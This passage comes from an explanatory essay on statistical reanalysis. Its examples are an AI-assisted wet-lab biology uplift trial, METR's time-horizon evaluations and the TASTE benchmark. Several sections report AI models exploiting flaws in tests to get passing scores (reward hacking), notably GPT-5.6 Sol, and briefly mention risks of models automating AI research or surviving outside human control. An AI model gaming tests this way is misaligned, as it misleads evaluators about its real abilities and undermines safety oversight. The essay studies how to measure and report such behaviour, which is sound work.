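In another planned analysis, people with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02). This isn't separate evidence, because the calculation treats anyone who never succeeded as having taken the whole study period, so a group with more successes will almost automatically have a shorter average time. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI "did improve" performance on this task, but "probably improved" would be fairer.

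They had also planned to check whether AI helped some people more than others, again only for growing cells. Interaction tests for reasoning ability, biology experience and experience with AI gave p-values between 0.12 and 0.90. The odds ratios linking higher reasoning scores to success were almost the same in the internet and AI groups, 1.95 and 1.84. The link was significant in the internet group (p = 0.020) but not in the AI group (p = 0.075), but that difference doesn't show that AI makes up for weaker reasoning. The interaction tests don't show that everyone benefited equally either, because with 153 people they could detect only large differences between subgroups.

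### Twenty-one steps out of 22

The step-by-step result sounds the most impressive. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, from starting work to finishing, and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the last one in DNA assembly.

They do not list this analysis among the planned outcomes in their methods. They introduce it as a response to the low completion rates, and they call the findings on progress exploratory in their discussion. Their reason for adding it is sensible, since the registered milestones came late in each task and could not distinguish someone who had got halfway from someone who had never started.

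If the 22 steps were independent coin tosses, the chance of at least 21 favouring AI would be about one in 180,000, but they are far from independent. Nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to carry through to the end. The same people also worked on all four tasks.

Hong and colleagues dealt with the first of these problems by using only the furthest step each person reached in a task. In this analysis, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These probabilities correspond very roughly to one-sided p-values between 0.19 and 0.04, which are suggestive but far larger than one in 180,000.

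The count also depends on how the researchers defined the steps. The registered milestone for producing a virus required a laboratory measurement to exceed 25%. Ten people in each group reached it, and because the AI group was slightly larger, its success rate was slightly lower. The list of 22 steps uses a 5% threshold instead, and the AI group was ahead at that level. With the registered milestone, the count would have been 20 out of 22. The difference is small, but it shows why researchers should define the steps before seeing the results. Active Site's public summary gives another count, 16 out of 17.

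### How partial pooling works

The pooled model combines the tasks more carefully. It uses partial pooling, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average. In an invented example with four tasks, AI changes the success rates by an estimated 13, 7, 3 and −3 percentage points, each with a standard error of 6 points.

The four estimates average 5 points, and their variance is about 45. Chance alone would produce a variance of 6², or 36, which leaves about 9, or a fifth of the total, for real differences between the tasks. Partial pooling therefore keeps a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average.

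| Task | Estimated alone | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|
| A | +13 | +6.6 |
| B | +7 | +5.4 |
| C | +3 | +4.6 |
| D | −3 | +3.4 |

Task A on its own looks like a finding, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 25 points. After pooling, the interval runs from about −1 to 14. It is narrower, because the other tasks supply information, but it now includes zero. Task D borrows so much from the others that its estimate changes sign. (These intervals treat the variance of 9 as known. With only four tasks it is very uncertain, and a full analysis would allow for that.)

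Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that pooling the outcomes is better than a Bonferroni correction. A correction leaves the estimate for task A at 13 and widens the interval around it. But if task A had the largest estimate partly by luck, 13 is probably too high, and a wider interval doesn't fix that. They also object to the usual assumption that the true effect is exactly zero, because they rarely believe it. They worry more about getting the direction of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size.

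They tested the method on a simulation of eight schools whose coaching programmes differed only slightly in how well they worked. With separate estimates, at least one pair of schools differed significantly in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences were in the right direction. With partial pooling, a significant difference appeared in 5% of simulations, and 89% of those differences were in the right direction.

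Pooling doesn't always make researchers more cautious. When Gelman and colleagues compared mathematics scores across American states, pooling found more clear differences than a standard correction for multiple comparisons did. The real differences between states are large, and pooling pulls estimates together less when the real differences are larger.

The method's drawback is that it "puts more of a burden on the model". In *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, Gelman (2016) says that his result holds if the assumed spread of true effects and the model of the data are correct. In the blog post *In one of life's horrible ironies*, he also joked that he had written a paper on why we needn't worry about multiple comparisons and then spent much of his time worrying about them. The two positions are compatible because partial pooling deals with the comparisons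 inside the model, while the forking-paths argument concerns the choices an analyst makes before fitting it.

### What pooling added to the trial

Hong and colleagues fitted their pooled model after seeing that few people had completed the tasks. The model combines all five tasks and allows for some participants being more skilled than others. That allowance is important, as the same people tended to succeed repeatedly, partly because only those who had grown cells could go on to produce a virus. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at the others, the share of people who completed all three would be the product of the three success rates, which is 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without. The actual shares were 5.2% and 6.6%.

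For all three core tasks together, the model estimates that people with AI were 1.32 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.69–2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79. As with task D in the example, the model turned an unfavourable result into a favourable estimate by drawing on other results. For a typical new task of this kind, the estimated ratio is 1.42 (0.74–2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

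This analysis has some strengths. Hong and colleagues modelled all the tasks together, as Gelman (2017) recommends, including the DNA task, where the AI group did slightly worse. They compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting, a criterion that doesn't depend on whether AI seemed to help. The two best versions were almost tied, and all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice between them matters little.

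The decision to pool the outcomes, however, followed a null result. If 13 people with AI had completed the core tasks instead of four, the researchers would have had much less reason to look for a more sensitive analysis. No model can adjust for the analyses researchers would have run if the data had been different.

Fitting a statistical model also doesn't show whether the tasks are similar enough for their results to inform one another. Hong and colleagues found that the AI models often gave wrong answers on the DNA task, while participants got usable instructions for growing cells. This is a specific reason to think AI helps less with the DNA task, and pulling that task's result towards the average partly hides any such difference.

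The figure of 1.42 could also mislead, because someone who hears that AI made novices "1.4 times as successful" would probably imagine more extra successes than the trial produced. Across all five tasks, the AI group had 150 successes out of a possible 385 and the internet group had 129 out of 380, a ratio of 1.15. This ratio is lower partly because the easy tasks account for most of the successes. On the warm-up task, 78% of people succeeded without AI, so even perfect results with AI would give a ratio of only 1.29.

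### How much uplift the null result rules out

The trial had little power because the core tasks were so hard. When Hong and colleagues chose the sample size, they assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given a 90% chance of a significant result. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so the AI group needed at least 13 successes, or 17%, to reach p < 0.05.

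They estimate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Even these figures look too high, because a direct calculation for the Fisher's test they used gives about 23% and 58%. They would have needed roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Although the trial had low power, its confidence intervals still rule out some effects. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The table compares the upper ends of these intervals with forecasts from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate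 predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Highest uplift in the 95% interval | – | – | 6.9 points | 2.6 |

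All three expectations were too high when measured as a difference, but the trial does not rule out any of them when measured as a ratio. It cannot even exclude the ratio it was designed to detect. Whether the trial is strong evidence against a large uplift therefore depends on which measure matters, and a researcher who picks the measure after seeing this table can get either answer.

The difference measures how many more people out of 100 could do the work with AI help, which is closer to what a risk assessment needs. But it depends heavily on how hard the tasks are, and a very hard test will seem to rule out a large difference. If nobody in either group had succeeded, the interval for the difference would have run from about −5 to 5 points, however much AI had helped with the earlier stages.

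An equivalence test turns this kind of reading into a formal procedure. Before seeing the data, the researchers name a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. They then try to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least as large as the margin, instead of the hypothesis that it is zero, as in an ordinary test. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, but a safety evaluation needs only one because only harmful uplift matters. At the 0.05 level, the researchers can conclude that the uplift is smaller than the margin if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin.

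For this trial, the upper end of that interval is about 5.4 points. Hong and colleagues could therefore have claimed that AI gave no important uplift on the core tasks if they had set a margin of 10 points, but not if they had set one of 5. They report no margin, and note that there is no consensus on how much uplift would be meaningful. Any margin chosen now, including 10 points, would be post hoc.

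The forecasters' answers could help set a margin beforehand. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. Given that result, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A regulator could decide how much extra risk is tolerable and work back to a margin, although forecasts of such rare events are very uncertain.

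### How the result changed in the retelling

The paper's abstract reports the null result clearly and labels the pooled model as post hoc. It concludes that AI "did not substantially increase" completion but was "associated with a modest performance benefit". The first claim is a little too strong, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling in completion. The second rests mostly on analyses chosen after the main result, and "modest" fits the middle of the pooled estimate's range better than its upper end of 2.62.

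Active Site's public summary has a more serious problem. It gives the completion rates of 5% and 7%, then puts the likely uplift between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range matches the interval from the post-hoc model, but a reader would assume it comes from the completion rates, which give a range of 0.24 to 2.62. The summary also reports the count of steps without saying that it was exploratory.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for the evaluation group METR that AI "showed signs of helpfulness at individual steps" but had no significant effect on success across the core tasks. The word "signs" is suitably cautious, though he doesn't mention that the researchers examined the steps only later. He also warns against relying on a trial like this alone, since participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

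Outside accounts lost more of the detail. The blog post *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes a 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement", but that number comes from the pooled model, which estimated success at whole tasks, and not from the analysis of steps. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports no significant improvement in completing the tasks, "although modest gains in intermediate progress were observed". That is true, but readers cannot tell that the first result comes from a planned analysis and the second from an exploratory one.

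After learning of the null result, 65 forecasters answered Parry and colleagues again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small decrease is reasonable, because the forecasters had expected an uplift of about 15 points and the trial gave good evidence against one that large. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that AI gave no help at all.

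### A large effect on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), another study from February 2026, found a much bigger effect with AI models of about the same age. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

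The study is less rigorous than the laboratory trial in some ways. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written questions, alternating between using AI and working without it, so a large number of answers came from very few people. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. A few participants found some of the questions posted online in full. But these problems are unlikely to explain such a large effect. A simple explanation is that the AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices did with AI help, so a novice could do well just by passing on the models' answers.

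AI probably raised accuracy on the computer tasks by a larger factor than it raised completion of the laboratory tasks, since the laboratory trial's interval for the ratio ends at 2.62, almost exactly where the other study's begins. It would still be wrong to say that one study found uplift and the other found none. The studies also measured very different outcomes. A wrong answer on a computer task lost only that question, whereas failing any core laboratory task meant failing the primary outcome. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

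As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer AI models, which are far more capable than those of mid-2025. Righetti puts the cost of the original at $1.9 million and would like such trials every six months. A repeat could use the pooled model or the 22 steps as its primary outcome, since both draw on far more information than nine complete successes. The researchers would have to register the tasks, the model and the margin before anyone started work.

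## Rescoring AI test runs after the results are known

Active Site's researchers lowered a success threshold without knowing which participants had used AI. People who test AI models rarely have that protection, because they usually discover that a test is faulty by examining runs whose scores they already know. They may then rescore the test by changing which answers or runs count as successes.

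There are often good reasons to rescore test runs after seeing the results. An answer key may be wrong. A task may be broken, for instance because its instructions are ambiguous or it needs a tool that the model doesn't have. Or the model may have passed by exploiting a flaw in the test software or by using a method that the task forbids.

The problem of reanalysis after a null result also arises when AI test runs are rescored. Many safety evaluations produce a score instead of a p-value, and a developer may have promised extra safeguards if the score crosses a threshold. Rescoring can move a model across that threshold in either direction. A developer has a reason to look for runs wrongly marked as failures if it wants to advertise its model, or for runs wrongly marked as passes if it wants to avoid the safeguards.

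### Checking only the failures

Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 questions, and 10 of the 200 answer keys are wrong. The model passed five of those 10 questions by giving the wrong answer listed in the key, and failed the other five even though its answers were right.

| Questions checked | Wrong keys found | Passes after correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | 60% |
| The 80 failures | 5 | 125 | 62.5% |
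| The 120 passes | 5 | 115 | 57.5% |
| All 200 | 10 | 120 | 60% |

Every correction in the table is right, but checking only the failures raises the score from 120 to 125, while checking every run leaves it at 120. Auditing only the failures would take the model over the threshold if extra safeguards were required at 62%, and auditing only the passes would take it below the threshold if they were required at 58%. The experimenter who checked only the volunteer's recorded misses against the video made the same mistake.

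Dropping the faulty questions instead of correcting them doesn't solve this. Without the five faulty questions it failed, the model has 120 passes out of 195, or 61.5%. Without any of the ten faulty questions, it has 115 out of 190, or 60.5%.

Wrong answer keys are rarely split so evenly between passes and failures. A model that knows the subject will usually fail a question whose key is wrong, so a full audit often raises a strong model's score. Finding most of the errors among the failures therefore doesn't prove bias, but an auditor has to check the passes too to know how many errors they contain. If there are too many questions to check, the auditor can check the same share of each group, chosen at random.

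### What a time horizon measures

The evaluation group METR has had to deal with broken tasks and exploits in its best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model spends. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

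Each model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human needs for a task, the model's predicted chance of passing is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, *h* is about 12 hours and β about 0.6. The predicted pass rate is 80% for tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes, 50% for 12-hour tasks and 40% for 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so shallow at the long end, a small change in the number of long tasks passed can change the horizon a great deal.

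### Seven broken tasks out of 170

In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks and estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then looked for reasons the estimate might be too low.

METR first reviewed many of the failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some of the failures seemed genuine, but seven tasks (4% of the total) were faulty. Some were ambiguous, and others assumed tools that the model lacked. Without those seven, the horizon rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this "a highly biased procedure" because it had examined only failures, and kept the original figure as its main result. The 4% also probably understates the share of faulty tasks, since a review of failures would miss tasks that pass bad solutions.

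Removing the seven tasks also raised the estimate for the older GPT-5 by about 28%. The audit could therefore have made both models look more capable than they were, but it had little effect on the comparison between them.

The other check was for exploits. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as real exploits. METR had counted those 14 as failures. They were only about 4% of the runs, but counting them as successes would have raised the horizon to about 3 hours 48 minutes.

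| | All 170 tasks | Without the 7 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits count as failures | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 28 min |
| Exploits count as successes | 3 h 48 min | 5 h 15 min |

Looking for exploits only among apparent successes is less of a problem than looking for broken tasks only among failures. An exploit can turn a failure into a pass but will hardly ever do the opposite, so a run in which an exploit didn't work is already scored correctly. But searching only the successes misses failed attempts, which matter to anyone who wants to know how often a model tries to exploit tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a search that began with suspiciously high scores. METR then read every run in the affected groups of tasks and found far more exploits, because many attempts had failed.

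The choice between the four figures did not affect the safety conclusion. The highest estimate, 5 hours 15 minutes, has a 95% interval that ends at 17.4 hours, and METR thought that even a horizon of nearly 20 hours would be too short for a model to pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research or surviving on its own outside human control.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Seven months later, the choice of rule mattered far more. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected exploits at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

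| How exploits count | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. All three come from the same runs, so the gap is due to the scoring rule rather than chance. The intervals don't include uncertainty about which rule is right, because each is calculated assuming its own rule is correct.

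The shape of the curve helps explain why the gap is so large. If Sol's curve were as shallow as that of Claude Opus 4.6, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would correspond to passing 45%, 71% and 84% of 16-hour tasks. (In reality, the slope would also change with the scoring rule.) Going from 45% to 84% is a big improvement, but the pass rate less than doubles while the horizon grows 24-fold.

Very few long tasks constrain the curve, too. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in the newer set were designed to take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. A horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as the longest task Sol attempted. METR regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and this covers two of the three estimates and much of the interval around the third.

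### What question each rule answers

An invented example shows how the rules differ. In 100 attempts at long tasks, a model passes 30 without exploiting the test, passes 40 by exploiting it, and fails 30.

Counting exploits as failures gives a pass rate of 30%, which measures how often the model did the task as intended. This rate suits someone who wants to use the model for real work, since an exploit leaves the work undone.

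Counting the 40 attempts that used exploits as successes gives 70%, which is how often the model got a passing score by any means. Few people want that figure for its own sake, but it is also the upper limit on the model's success rate if exploits had been impossible, since at best it would have passed all 40 properly. The lower limit is 30%, since it might have passed none of them.

Leaving the exploits out gives 30 passes in 60 attempts, or 50%. This is the model's pass rate without exploits only if it would have passed half of the other 40 attempts too. If the model tends to exploit tests when it is stuck, the remaining attempts are the easier ones and 50% is too high. Regrouping the heart patients in STICH by the treatment they received had a similar flaw. For Sol, leaving the exploits out also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches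 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

For a safety evaluation, the standard rule is the least cautious of the three because it counts a model that exploited a task as unable to do it, when the model may have just taken an easier route. The more often a capable model exploits tests, the less capable it appears. Quoting only the 11.3 hours as reassurance could be the reverse error of hiding a real ability, while quoting only the 270 hours as a warning would treat every exploit as proof of skill at the task itself.

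METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It based its safety verdict on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgement was reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than a direct measurement would have been, because the developer supplied the benchmark scores and a trend based on earlier models can't rule out that a new model has departed from it.

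METR had considered a horizon of 20 hours too short to be catastrophic. The standard estimate is below 20 hours and the other two are above it, so the outcome of a policy based on the horizon alone would have depended on the scoring rule. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put this dependence in its headline, which is more useful to readers than any one of the estimates.

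### Whether the rule came before the results

METR was already counting exploits as failures before it evaluated Sol. It calls this the standard methodology, and it used the same rule when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the previous November. The 11.3 hours is therefore the planned result, and the other two figures show how much that result changes when exploits are treated differently.

A fixed rule still leaves room for judgement about individual runs. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible exploits, and then several people review the flagged runs and decide the scores. They do this after the runs are finished, when they can see how each decision would change the estimate. Gauquelin's judgements about which athletes were eminent were vulnerable in the same way. Nothing suggests that METR's reviewers favoured one outcome, and in the November evaluation they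 rescored only unambiguous exploits. But METR's summary of the Sol evaluation doesn't report how many runs they rescored or how many were borderline, so readers can't tell how much a stricter or more lenient reviewer would have changed the 11.3-hour estimate.

OpenAI also had to approve the summary before publication. METR says it understood this review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

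New runs could show what Sol would have done without exploits, if the testers first closed the loopholes and made the instructions clearer. No scoring rule can recover this from the existing runs. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models use exploits, so the exploit rate depends partly on the test.

### Correcting every model at once

A broken task affects every model that attempts it, so correcting only one model's results makes comparisons with the others unfair, even if the correction is right.

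METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks in January 2026 with a version called Time Horizon 1.1. It removed 15 of the 170 original tasks, updated 53 and added 73. Of the 53 updates, 40 changed the task's definition and 13 changed only the estimate of how long the task takes a human. METR therefore removed or redefined 55 of the original tasks, almost a third. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to exploit and scoring errors. The review of failed runs two months earlier had found only seven faulty tasks.

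METR then re-estimated 14 models, including these:

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Some estimates rose and others fell, which would be surprising if someone had looked for changes in one direction. Most of the new estimates were within the old 95% intervals. But the revision made progress since 2023 look faster, with the horizon of the leading models doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

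The table also shows that mixing old and new scores can reverse a ranking. On the old tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes in METR's January figures, and GPT-5 had 138. METR re-estimated 14 models that month, including GPT-5 but not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5's new horizon was 214 minutes, so anyone who compared it with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's old 173 would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was worse.

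Only part of the change was a correction. METR had no strict criteria for choosing tasks, and thinks the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old. The new horizons therefore measure something slightly different. METR had also switched to new testing software. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, and found that the switch accounted for a relatively small share of the changes.

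The second correction was to the statistics. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software penalised steep curves when it fitted the data, so every curve came out a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

This is similar to the misaligned answer key in the coin-toss example. The error was in the calculation, anyone with the data can check it, and METR fixed it for all models together. The fix also made the latest models look less impressive, so METR is unlikely to have made it to get a more striking result.

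### How much other choices matter

After one mistake was found, METR tried a range of alternatives to see what else could change the results. It looked most closely at Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon of any model at the time.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 hours |
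| Same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that are not public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the model's estimated horizon falls even though it is given extra passes. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower, which raised the estimates for long tasks. With the failures changed to passes, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Anyone who rescores runs should recalculate the horizon instead of assuming that more passes make it longer.

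The third row shows that fixing an error doesn't settle which analysis is best. When METR tested how well each method predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, using the same slope for every model did better than the corrected standard method. METR kept the standard method for its published estimates. It has some reason to change the method, but would preferably do so before testing the next models.

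Using only private tasks is also defensible, because a developer might have trained its model on the public ones. Only about 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts the estimate by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Most of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks that suit this model well, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

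All the alternatives in the table give lower estimates than the standard method, so 12 hours is probably somewhat high. But they all fall within the 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR says the largest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the set. None of the alternatives changes the estimate nearly as much as the treatment of exploits did for Sol.

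### Criticism that rescoring cannot answer

Some critics object to the measurement itself. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample. METR's own figures support part of this. When it released Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR later calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed as 16 hours could easily take only four. The estimates for the longest tasks are the most likely to be too high, for the same reason that the volunteer's best afternoon probably exaggerates her ability.

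Witkin goes further and says it is hard to identify anything of substance that the benchmark measures, but that seems too strong. The human times affect every model's horizon, so errors in them weaken a comparison between two models much less than they weaken the claim that either one can do 12 hours of human work.

Forecasters also have to choose which growth curve to fit to the horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits several and argues that the data can't distinguish between them. Three of the curves reach a horizon of one month at average dates between November 2027 and September 2028, and a horizon of 125 years between December 2029 and July 2032. A fourth, which levels off, almost never reaches either. An analyst who picks a curve after seeing these dates can make progress look faster or slower without rescoring any runs.

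*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. It argues that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than automatically scored tests. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that models do worse when people judge their work as a whole. Correcting every answer key and removing every exploit would not close this gap between tests and real work, because it comes from the choice of tasks.

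METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. That is more than double the standard estimate for Sol, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, so some of the increase may reflect the change of tasks rather than progress.

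## How to carry out and report a reanalysis

METR could show how much its scoring rule mattered because it had kept every run and published the standard estimate next to the alternatives. Anyone who reanalyses data can do the same by working in a fixed order:

1. Preserve the original result and restate it.
2. Write down the reason for the change and the new analysis before looking further.
3. Hide the group labels while deciding what to exclude or re-mark.
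4. List the other defensible analyses and run them all.
5. Work out how often the whole search would find something by chance.
6. Confirm the finding on data that played no part in the search.

The AI evaluation TASTE is a good practice case because its main result is close to null and there are many tempting ways to reanalyse it.

### What TASTE measures

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote proposals in response to research questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues used these scores to build 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly preferred one proposal to the other. A model's score is the share of pairs in which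 it picks the preferred proposal, so guessing gives 50% on average.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Other researchers agreed with the preferences an estimated 77% of the time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92), or 5.2 percentage points. On a two-sided test, a score is significantly above chance at 56 or more correct answers (61%) and significantly below it at 36 or fewer (39%). If two models make unrelated errors, their scores must differ by about 14 points for the gap to be significant. A newer model that scores 50% is therefore not clearly a worse judge than Fable 5.

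### Preserve and restate the original result

The analyst first saves the raw data, the code and the published figures, then checks that the original analysis still gives the published number. If it doesn't, she has found an error and should resolve it before trying anything new. She then restates the result with its count, denominator, interval and settings.

The restated TASTE result is that Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal in about 55 of 92 pairs, with a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. The p-value is about 0.04 one-sided and 0.08 two-sided. Fable 5 used its highest reasoning effort and saw the scoring guide the researchers had used. Baig and colleagues averaged its answers over both orders of the proposals and over versions of the question with and without the research prompts.

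The human figure needs the same care because it covers only 85 pairs. The comparison researchers gave no strict preference on the other seven, whereas the models had to answer all 92. The preferences are also less varied than "ten researchers" suggests, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 and the top three together supplied 79.

Errors in the answer key can hide real ability. If the key and the comparison researchers are wrong equally often and independently, 77% agreement between them implies that about 13% of the key is wrong. A perfect judge would then score only about 87%, and a judge who is right 70% of the time would score about 65%. In an earlier exercise, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human-written proposals with AI-written ones, and each kind won about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so their choices carried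 almost no information, and the even split is little evidence that the two kinds were equally good.

### Write down the reason and the new analysis

Next, the analyst writes a dated note that gives the reason for the change, the exact new analysis, and the result that would count against her idea. She also lists everything she has already seen. The note doesn't make the new analysis a preplanned one, but it shows readers when the planning began. At this point she also asks herself whether she would have made the same change if the result had gone the other way.

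One reason to reanalyse TASTE is that the models often seem not to have followed an instruction. The guide for researchers included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, and the models were shown this too. But when both proposals answered the same prompt, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well they did so, compared with 5% when the prompts were different.

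An analyst could act on this in several ways, which give very different results for Fable 5. Except for the published figure, the figures for all 92 pairs combine the scores that Baig and colleagues give for the two kinds of pair.

| Pairs counted | Research prompts | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 92 (published result) | Shown and hidden, averaged | 60% |
| All 92 | Shown | 61% |
| All 92 | Hidden | 58% |
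| 74 from different prompts | Shown | 69% |
| 74 from different prompts | Hidden | 61% |
| 18 from the same prompt | Shown | 31% |
| 18 from the same prompt | Hidden | 47% |
| All 92 | Shown for the 74, hidden for the 18 | 65% |

If prompts distract the models, the even-handed change is to hide them everywhere, which lowers Fable 5's score slightly. The score rises to 69% only if the analyst drops the same-prompt pairs and keeps the prompts visible on the rest. Baig and colleagues keep 60% as the main result, but their public summary mentions the 69% as a reason to think that future models could catch up with researchers. The summary leaves out the 61% score on the remaining pairs with the prompts hidden.

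The evidence that prompts mislead models is stronger than the evidence that Fable 5 has good judgement. The gap between Fable 5's 69% and 31% is about three standard errors, so it passes a simple interaction test. Hiding the prompts tests the explanation directly, and 16 of the 19 models did better on same-prompt pairs without them. But all the models answered the same 18 pairs, so those 16 improvements are much weaker evidence than 16 separate experiments would be.

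### Hide the labels while making decisions

In a blind analysis, the person making the decisions can't see how those decisions affect the result. Particle physicists sometimes have a computer add a secret number to a measurement and remove it only after the team has agreed on the analysis. In an experiment with two groups, a colleague can rename the groups A and B, or shuffle everyone's labels. The analyst then decides how to handle exclusions, re-marking and missing answers, and records those decisions before the colleague restores the labels.

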